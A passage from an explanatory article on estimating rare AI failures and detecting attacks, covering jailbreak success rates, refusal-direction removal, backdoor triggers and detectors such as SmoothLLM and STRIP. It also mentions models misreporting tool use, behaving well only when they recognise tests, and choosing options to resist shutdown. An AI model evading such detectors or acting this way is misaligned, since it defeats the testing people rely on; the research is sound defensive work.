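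Comparisons between models are somewhat more stable, because the tester can give every model the same prompts. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning repeated itself more often than Qwen3.8-27B with either surrogate, but its rate was 1.2 times as high with one and seven times as high with the other.

In principle, importance sampling could convert a rate from one reference distribution to another. The tester would weight each failure by the probability of its prompt in real use divided by its probability in the test. Nobody knows how probable RareTrap's prompts are in real use, but for almost all of them the probability is probably close to zero. The converted estimate would then depend almost entirely on ordinary prompts, which the test hardly ever draws. If one real prompt in a million resembled RareTrap's, GPT-5.4's rate of 1.3% on those prompts would add about 1.3 long replies per 100 million prompts,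 and its rate on all other prompts would still be unknown.

More natural inputs don't remove this dependence. Kim and colleagues use math problems that read like real questions, but they give each number in a template the same probability. If they had left 2/7 off one template's list of fractions, gpt-oss-20b's measured failure rate on that template would have fallen by about four-fifths. Wu and Hilton's rates apply to strings of independent tokens, which don't form sentences even under their "English" distribution. A tester can instead sample from realistic conversations, as OpenAI does when it simulates deployment before a release, but Eshra and colleagues note that this approach loses precision when failures are rare enough.

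## The failure probability of a single prompt

Even with realistic conversations, a tester who samples one reply to each prompt learns very little about any one prompt. A single refusal rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above 95%, by the equation behind the rule of three. A hundred refusals in a row to the same prompt rule out probabilities above 3%, and 10,000 rule out those above 0.03%.

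Some testers use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes a test repeatable, but it hides the failure probability. Under greedy decoding, a model with a 60% chance of opening its reply with a refusal and a 40% chance of opening with an offer to help will refuse every time, just like a model that would help only once in a billion replies.

### Ten thousand replies to the same request

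Angell and colleagues measured how much testing with a single greedy reply can miss. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, worded plainly, with no tricks to get around the models' training. For each request, they took one greedy reply and then 10,000 sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
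|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With more samples per request, the number of requests that got a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5 to 232. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, because it failed on fewer requests, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

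The last column counts requests, so requests with very different failure probabilities count the same. A request with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, and one that fails half the time is almost certain to be counted.

Counting this way also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 acceptable replies, about 63% of requests would appear to fail even if the model never failed. The judge's error rate on Olmo-3-7B's replies is probably much lower, because a rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to produce the whole 17.9%. The error rate may be higher for models that phrase their refusals differently.

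### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring a failure probability of one in 10,000 to within 10% would take about a million replies to each prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They draw replies from a less safe copy of the model and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

To make the copy, they run the original model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtract the average activations for one group from those for the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of each activation's component along this direction makes the model refuse less often, and the researchers can choose how much to remove.

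If 200 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful and each harmful reply has a weight of 1/4,000, the estimated failure probability is (200/500) × (1/4,000), or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have about a 5% chance of including at least one failure.

Real weights are much less even, because the weight of a reply is a product of ratios, one for each token. If the two models' log probabilities differ by a random amount of about 0.2 nats on each token, the differences over 200 tokens typically add up to about 2.8 nats, a factor of 17 in the weight. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the copy close to the original in two further ways. They can blend the two models' probabilities at every token, and they can have the copy generate only the first few tokens before switching to the original model. The ratios are exactly 1 after the switch, so switching after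 20 tokens reduces the typical variation in this example to a factor of about 2.4.

They use the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, then apply the same settings to all the requests. With 1,000 replies per request, most of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

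This check covers only the more common failures, because it leaves out every request with no harmful reply in 10,000 direct samples. The direct estimates are also rough. For a request that failed in ten of the 10,000 samples, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the published estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far below what direct sampling could confirm. Such estimates may also be too low if the copy rarely fails in the way that the original usually does, as in the earlier example with two types of failure.

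The method also works on harmless questions. Angell and colleagues used two sets of 20 leading questions to test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). One question asks about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size they tried, and its advantage was largest for the rarest failures.

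In a 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri describe a method that uses a less safe copy without any weights. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a copy that has had its refusal direction removed:

blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × copy.

At α = 0 the blend is the unsafe copy, and at α = 1 it is the original model. They found that once the blend complied with a harmful request less than half the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate fell roughly linearly as α rose. They measure the rate at values of α where compliance is still common and extend the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the estimated rate for the original model is one in 100,000.

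To test this, they took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which it would answer at least once in 100,000 replies. Their method predicted this as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies. It also beat importance sampling, but their version drew every reply entirely from the unsafe copy, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the importance weights from becoming extreme.

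Pernice and Aranguri scored the predictions by AUROC, which depends only on how the estimates are ranked and would be the same if every estimate were ten times too low. Nobody has a theoretical reason to expect the straight line, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

Dorman and colleagues use no second model at all. Their method, from statistical physics, requires only a score that rises gradually towards failure. They tested it on TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and treated text that is hard to read as the failure. Their score is a standard readability index:

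A = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

The researchers start from one story opening about a rhinoceros and a finished continuation. They cut the continuation at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. This samples continuations in proportion to the model's own probability multiplied by e^(bA), where A is the continuation's score. When b is 1, scoring five points higher increases this multiplier by a factor of about 150. The researchers increase b in ten stages, combine the samples, and reweight them to recover the original probabilities.

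With about 400 million generated tokens, Dorman and colleagues could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than they could with 4.2 million direct samples, which use the same number of tokens. Their estimates of the smallest probabilities are still rough. Doubling the length of the run changed some of these by almost as much as the estimate itself, so the researchers consider them likely to be accurate only to the order of magnitude.

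Some of the hardest continuations repeated a single syllable dozens of times. The model gave these continuations a high probability, although the training stories contain nothing like them. In this case, the most extreme failures were different in kind from ordinary difficult sentences, and a tester could not have predicted them by studying milder cases. Unlike most safety failures, readability also varies by degrees. Dorman and colleagues say that for a yes-or-no failure, a tester would first have to construct a smooth score that tracks it.

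### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues used their estimator to measure how much ordinary rewording changes the probability of a harmful reply. They asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 paraphrases of each request, with no instruction to make them more persuasive. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four of the 313 requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases.

Many of the paraphrases changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ under the original wording and 0.19 under the worst paraphrase. Getting a harmful reply would take about a million attempts on average with the original wording and about five with the paraphrase. The log probability rose by 12.2 nats, which is more than the largest drop that Mishra and colleagues caused with an irrelevant number in a physics problem, although they measured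 the probability of the correct answer rather than of a failure.

The researchers also checked the effect by direct sampling, which doesn't depend on the weights. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to its worst paraphrase.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, original wording | Requests with a harmful reply, worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
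| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These figures show how widely the failure probability varies among wordings that a user might choose. A tester who has measured it precisely for one wording may be wrong by a factor of thousands in assuming the same probability for another. The figures don't show that paraphrasing a request generally makes it more dangerous. Even if the original wording were no more or less dangerous than the paraphrases on average, it would be the worst of the 26 versions for only about one request in 26, so the worst paraphrase would nearly always look more dangerous than the original.

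Some of the variation may come from changes in meaning. One request asked for help tricking a shop into giving a refund. The paraphrase left out the word "trick", which made the request sound more honest, and a model could reasonably be more willing to help. The judge reads the request as well as the reply, so the wording could affect its verdict too.

### Forecasting from near misses

A *near miss* is a prompt that has not produced a failure but is unusually likely to produce one. When failure probabilities vary widely between prompts, a few prompts can account for much of the risk in a large set, and near misses in a small test may show how likely the worst prompts in a larger set are to produce failures.

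The simplest forecast assumes that new prompts will resemble the tested ones. Let F(τ) be the share of tested prompts with a failure probability of at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of tested prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 63%. Angell and colleagues applied this formula to 30% of their paraphrases and predicted the other 70% well. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups usually contained wordings of the same request. The test therefore doesn't show how well the formula would predict the risk from new requests. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst tested prompt. If no tested prompt exceeds τ, F(τ) = 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts.

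Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go beyond the worst tested prompt by using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. One of its central theorems states that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. The researchers assume that the relevant form here is the Gumbel distribution. They convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score,

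ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit. If the largest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the share of prompts above a high score ψ satisfies

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is a straight line, so Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

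Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same fraction. If the top 1-in-100 prompt in a test has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has one of 10⁻⁴, the exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is that it will keep falling by a third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
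|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |

If a tester instead assumed that the probability would keep growing a hundredfold at each step, they would forecast 1% for 10,000 prompts and 100% for 100,000.

The forecast covers the worst single prompt. If each of the 100,000 prompts received one reply, the chance of at least one failure would be somewhat more than 10% under the same law, because many slightly safer prompts add to the risk. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and note that it can be high even when no individual prompt fails often.

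A small error in the measurements has a large effect on the forecast. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the 1-in-1,000 value depends on a single prompt, which would be different in another random sample. If that prompt's probability were about three times lower, at 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. If it were three times higher, the forecast would rise to about 6%.

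The argument for the Gumbel distribution is partly an analogy. When developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its average loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training. Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, and so might follow a similar law. The analogy makes the law plausible but doesn't establish it, so the case for it depends mainly on how accurate the forecasts are.

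### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

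They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one reply per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

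An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to a factor of about 250. The direction of the errors matters too, since a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also report that forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method therefore usually gives useful forecasts but sometimes very bad ones, and a developer has no obvious way to tell which is which. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error of forecasts about 10,000 prompts from 2.2 to 1.3.

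The researchers also made forecasts without any adversarial prompts. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as law and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose such an option, with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Forecasting matters most when no system prompt in the test has yet made the bad option the more likely choice. The advantage was much smaller in those cases, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what the model would do in a real task.

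### What can make a forecast wrong

In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues approximated the probability of failure with the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing harmful information, or one key word within that sentence. Computing this probability takes a single run of the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A prompt that makes the chosen sentence more likely might make a more natural version less likely.

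They checked this by sampling full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5, whereas assuming that the worst tested prompt would remain the worst was off by a factor of about 3. When the highest probability rose from below one half among the tested prompts to above one half in the larger set, they predicted the change 75% of the time. With only 100 or sometimes 500 replies per prompt, the check covers failure probabilities of roughly one in a few hundred and above. The much smaller probabilities in the main experiments apply only to the stand-in sentences.

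A judge's false alarms can make a forecast too low. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000, whatever the prompt. In the worked example, the 1-in-100 prompt would appear to have a failure probability of about 0.01% instead of 0.0001%, and the 1-in-1,000 prompt about 0.02% instead of 0.01%. Because the probability now seems to grow more slowly, the forecast for 100,000 prompts falls from 1.7% to about 0.07%. Random variation in the number of failures can also distort the line, particularly if the tester samples few replies per prompt.

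The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If one deployed prompt in 1,000 belonged to a new group that fails 10% of the time, a set of 100,000 would include about 100 such prompts, and the forecast of 1.7% for the worst prompt would be far too low. Attackers break this assumption when they change their prompts after the first ones fail. If a failure depends on a trigger, a specific feature that switches it on, and no tested prompt contains it, the highest scores may not reflect the failure at all. Jones and colleagues did not study any of these changes. Their forecasts covered sets of prompts at most about 1,000 times as large as the test set, and real deployments can be much larger.

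All the models in these experiments are smaller or older than today's leading models. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3 and 3.5, which are several generations old. Eshra and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, but they used greedy decoding, so their results don't give the failure probability of any single prompt. Newer models may refuse more consistently, which would make their failure probabilities lower and harder to check. It is not clear whether they are also less sensitive to wording.

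Angell and colleagues' method should extend to reasoning models, because a tester can weight the reasoning and the answer together. But longer outputs mean multiplying more ratios, which probably makes the weights less even. Conversations with several turns would also require a model of how the user responds. In both cases the tester needs the model's parameters to build the less safe copy, so usually only the developer can do this for a commercial model.

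### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test prompts more representative by taking them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. Other models then judged the replacements for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, the researchers used the same judges on real traffic and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those from the test.

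OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rate of each behaviour would stay the same as in the previous model. But among the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer to the truth than that assumption for eight. The researchers revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results.

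Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any difference between old and new prompts. Most of the largest errors remained, so those errors must have come from differences between the test system and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real system.

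This modestly supports the assumption that future prompts will resemble current ones, at least between similar models released a few months apart. But it applies to average rates of fairly common behaviour, and the worst prompts could change much more than the average.

Replayed conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with 99% or more of conventional evaluations. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would therefore behave well less often in replayed conversations than in conventional evaluations.

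Like any random test, the simulation can miss rare failures. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. Developers could identify these conversations by estimating each prompt's failure probability, which would also reveal near misses that produced an acceptable reply. They would still be limited to conversations users have already had. If a new model comes with a new tool, the old conversations will contain few of the requests people make once they can use the tool.

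## Sensitivity as a warning about a particular input

The methods so far help testers before a model's release. An operator could also measure sensitivity on each input as it arrives, by changing the input slightly, running the model again, and holding the input back if the output changes too much. This doesn't require knowing the right answer. The case for doing it rests on three claims:

1. Inputs that someone has built to cause a failure lie close to the edge of the failure region, so small random changes often undo the failure.
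2. Ordinary inputs lie further from any such edge, so small changes rarely affect the output.
3. An attacker can't cheaply build an input that breaks this pattern.

Hill-climbing somewhat supports the claim about built inputs, because the search stops as soon as the judge reports a failure, which leaves the input barely inside the failure region. But an attacker can keep going, and a slightly larger change can make the model confident in its wrong answer, as in Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example.

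### Comparing answers before and after simplifying an image

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposes a detector that classifies each image as it arrives and again after simplifying, or squeezing, it. An image can be squeezed by rounding its colours to fewer levels, replacing each pixel with the median of a small block of pixels, or averaging similar patches. On handwritten digits, rounding every pixel to black (0) or white (1) removes many small changes. For example, if an attacker brightens a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, the change has no effect because the pixel still rounds to black.

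The detector computes its score by adding up the absolute changes in probability across all classes. If squeezing lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises that of "dog" from 0.1 to 0.8, the score is 1.4. The maximum is 2. With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest score. Xu and colleagues used only ordinary images to set the alarm threshold, choosing it so that about 5% of them would exceed it. They then tested the detector on successful adversarial examples from up to eleven attack methods, none of which was designed to evade it.

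| Images | Alarm threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds show that the claim about ordinary inputs holds much better for digits than for photographs. Squeezing hardly affects ordinary digits, and 95% of them score below 0.0029. But for about one in 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, squeezing moves more than half of the probability to other classes.

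Detection rates varied widely around the average, depending on the attack. The detector caught every CIFAR-10 image from some of the most precise methods, but only 21% of those from Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack. On ImageNet it caught 43% of the one-step images. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack is harder to detect because it makes larger changes. A larger change can move an image past the steep edge of the failure region into the flat interior, where squeezing has little effect. An attacker using a crude method could therefore evade this detector fairly often without knowing it exists.

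The detector also flagged 22% of the CIFAR-10 images on which an attack had failed. This could expose an attacker before an attack succeeds. If the alarms were independent, ten failed attempts would trigger at least one alarm 92% of the time. But ten ordinary photographs would do so 40% of the time, so a single alarm is weak evidence that a user is an attacker.

Other detectors use the same idea with different changes. The detector in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) cuts the image into patches, shuffles them repeatedly, and counts how often the answer changes. The one in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) alters the image lightly and compares the change in the network's answer with the change in its activations. The alterations are tuned on ordinary images to change the activations a lot and the answer only a little. An input is suspect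 if its answer changes unusually far relative to its activations. This should reduce false alarms on images that any alteration would affect strongly.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the answers to many noisy copies of an image to build a new classifier, for which sensitivity has a provable limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when the image has Gaussian noise of scale σ added to it. Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change if the image moves by less than

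R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "panda" and the other 1% "indri". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. No change to the image smaller than that can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance δ. The operator knows only that the base classifier answers "panda" on a share pA of the copies around the original image. Among all classifiers with that property, the one that loses the most votes after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. Its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original image, so after the move its share of "panda" votes is

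Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ).

This stays above one half as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when there are two classes. In the example, a move of 0.3 would leave "panda" with at least 87% of the votes. The expression matches the earlier formula relating noise to distance, but that formula estimated the distance to the base classifier's nearest error, while this one gives a guarantee about the smoothed classifier.

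The operator has to estimate pA by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound on pA of 0.9997, and R is 0.86 at σ = 0.25. A million copies with the same answer would raise R only to 1.13. More noise gives a larger radius but also makes images harder to recognise, as the ImageNet results show.

| Radius | Images with a correct answer certified to this radius | Accuracy on ordinary images |
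|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each row. For scale, a change of length 1.0 could move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift each of a thousand values by about 3% of that range.

A small radius can serve as a warning, because the answer may depend on details that an attacker could have added. A large radius shows that the answer is stable around the image received, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct. An attacker who has changed an image a lot may have moved it into a region where the smoothed classifier is stable but wrong.

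### Changing the characters of a prompt

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, which applies a similar idea to chatbots. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse to give. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, such as 10%, and gets a reply to every copy. It then checks which replies are refusals and returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

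Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. Suppose the random changes break a jailbreak in 80% of copies. With nine copies, the majority vote will be a refusal about 98% of the time. If the changes break the jailbreak in only 30% of copies, the majority vote will be a refusal about 10% of the time, so the operator would be safer using a single changed copy, which would produce a refusal 30% of the time.

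A few typos should stop a jailbreak that relies on an exact string of meaningless characters, but not one written in ordinary sentences. Tests in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) fit this expectation. On Vicuna-13B, an older open model, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of an attack that uses a meaningless string from 80% to 4%. For an attack that rewrites the request in natural language, the success rate fell only from 69% to 55%. SmoothLLM also cut the model's score on a test of following harmless instructions from 47% to 24%.

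Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but SmoothLLM also did poorly in a broader comparison. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested it with 16 attacks on six models, including GPT-5.2. The share of harmful replies fell from 26.5% to 22.8%. Their figures imply that SmoothLLM turned about 10.5% of replies from harmful to safe and 6.7% from safe to harmful. The 6.7% is not so surprising, because changing a prompt at random can also make a harmful reply more likely. SmoothLLM harmed ordinary use less than in Lin and colleagues' test, with scores on multiple-choice questions falling by 2.8 percentage points, but each run took an average of 104 seconds.

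Gradient Cuff, a detector from 2024, samples several replies to a prompt and records the share that are not refusals, called the refusal loss. If most replies are refusals, it rejects the prompt immediately. Otherwise, it shifts the prompt's embeddings slightly in several random directions, samples replies again, and estimates the slope of the refusal loss by finite differences. A steep slope suggests that the prompt only just avoids a refusal.

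One check takes 110 replies if we sample ten at the original prompt and ten at each of ten shifted versions. The check also measures the slope of the refusal probability rather than of its logarithm, which causes the problem that log probabilities solved for searches. In the logistic model, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal, so it is 210 times as steep at p = 0.3 as at p = 0.001. A jailbreak that almost never gets a refusal would therefore look as flat as a harmless question.

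*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gradient Cuff detected 90% of the jailbreaks from one attack, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts. But it raised false alarms on 12% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" A cautious model may come close to refusing such a question, which puts a harmless input near the boundary. When Zhang and colleagues added similar prompts to the detector's harmless examples, these false alarms fell to 8%, but detection also fell, to 85%.

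SmoothLLM did better in the same test. As a detector, it caught 95% of the jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 6% of ordinary prompts and 4% of those with alarming words. So whether ordinary inputs lie far from the boundary can depend on the kind of change.

### Adding noise to bring back a refusal

Lin and colleagues' detector looks for a small disturbance that makes the model refuse. People usually build a jailbreak by starting with a request that the model refuses and revising it until the model complies. Lin and colleagues therefore expect a small disturbance to make the model refuse a jailbreak, but not a harmless prompt, which did not begin as a refused request.

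The detector adds noise to a single number in the embedding of one token, either the last token or a random one. The researchers first scanned noise strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05, which took about an hour of computing per prompt. For every jailbreak they examined, some noise made the model refuse again, but no noise made it refuse a harmless prompt. Very strong noise turned the replies into gibberish.

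They had expected weak noise to have no effect, medium noise to cause refusals, and strong noise to produce gibberish. Instead, the strengths that caused refusals were mixed in with strengths that had no effect. A jailbreak in these models therefore seems to lie among many small regions of refusal and compliance, with no single boundary at a fixed distance, so an operator who tried only one disturbance could easily miss the effect.

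To avoid scanning every strength, Lin and colleagues looked at which tokens the successful disturbances had moved towards. For Llama 2, three tokens accounted for 90% of the cases. The final detector first tries disturbances towards such tokens, then random strengths. It flags the prompt if it finds a refusal within a set number of attempts. With 50 attempts, its detection rate was about 90%.

Trying many disturbances also creates more chances for a false alarm on a harmless prompt. If the attempts were independent, a detector making 50 attempts could keep its false-alarm rate at 1% only if each attempt caused a refusal less than 0.02% of the time.

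In the main tests, the false-alarm rate was at most 2%. The detection rate was at least 87% for four of the five attacks on all three models, but between 52% and 68% for the fifth and strongest attack. GuardReasoner, a separate model that judges prompts, detected 65% to 76% of jailbreaks from that attack but flagged 24% to 38% of harmless prompts.

Adding the noise requires access to the model's internals, but an operator can find disturbances on an open model and convert them into word changes for another model. With this method, the detector caught 56% of jailbreaks from the strongest attack on GPT-4.1 and 76% on Gemini 2.5. The detector can only help with failures that the model normally avoids by refusing. When a chatbot invents a fact or writes buggy code, there is usually no refusal to restore.

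### When the warning sign reverses

Some failures make a model less sensitive than usual. An attacker who can tamper with training data may plant a trigger, such as a small coloured square that makes a classifier answer "bird". When the square is present, changing the rest of the picture has almost no effect on the answer, so a detector that looks for high sensitivity would treat the picture as unusually safe.

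STRIP, a detector that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the opposite rule. It blends the input with many ordinary images, one at a time, and flags the input if the average entropy of the classifier's predictions is unusually low. Blending usually makes the predictions less certain, which raises the entropy. If the probabilities were spread evenly over ten classes, the entropy would be 2.30 nats. If a trigger survived the blending and kept "bird" at 99%, with the rest spread evenly, the entropy would be 0.08 nats.

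Whether low or high sensitivity is the warning sign depends on whether the change damages the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a five-character string in a prompt, and the operator changes each character with 10% probability. The trigger survives in 59% of copies, so most replies stay the same. A 30-character trigger survives in 4% of copies, so the output would usually change and the prompt would look highly sensitive. An attacker who knows the operator uses STRIP could also plant a trigger that stops working when the image is blended.

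An operator could raise an alarm at both extremes, but this would combine the false alarms of both rules. Many ordinary inputs are also insensitive, because a clear picture of a bird should still be classified as a bird after most small changes. STRIP needs changes strong enough to alter the model's output on ordinary inputs, while a detector of adversarial examples needs changes too weak to do so, so the two checks can't simply share the same changed copies. Both checks also examine inputs that already contain an attack, so they can't warn about a trigger that nobody has used yet.

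### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, even a detector with good test results can be wrong about nearly every input it flags. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. In a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real.

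In general, if r is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

When attacks are rare, this share depends mostly on the ratio of r to f. Raising detection from 95% to 100% barely changes it. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500. If attacks made up 1% of inputs, about 49% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

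Xu and colleagues note that most real inputs are harmless and that a detector with many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks, but they still set their target false-alarm rate at 5%. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, their CIFAR-10 results imply that only about 0.17% of alarms would be real.

Small tests can't show that a detector is good enough. Lin and colleagues saw no false alarms on 541 harmless prompts for two of the three models. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.55%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every attack. Showing that the rate is below 0.0095% would take about 32,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

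A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it rechecked every flagged input with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 90 attacks and 100 ordinary inputs would still be flagged per million inputs, so 47% of the final alarms would be real. Two sensitivity checks probably wouldn't be independent, since both are likely to flag the same borderline inputs. It would be better to combine sensitivity with a different kind of evidence, such as a judge that reads the reply.

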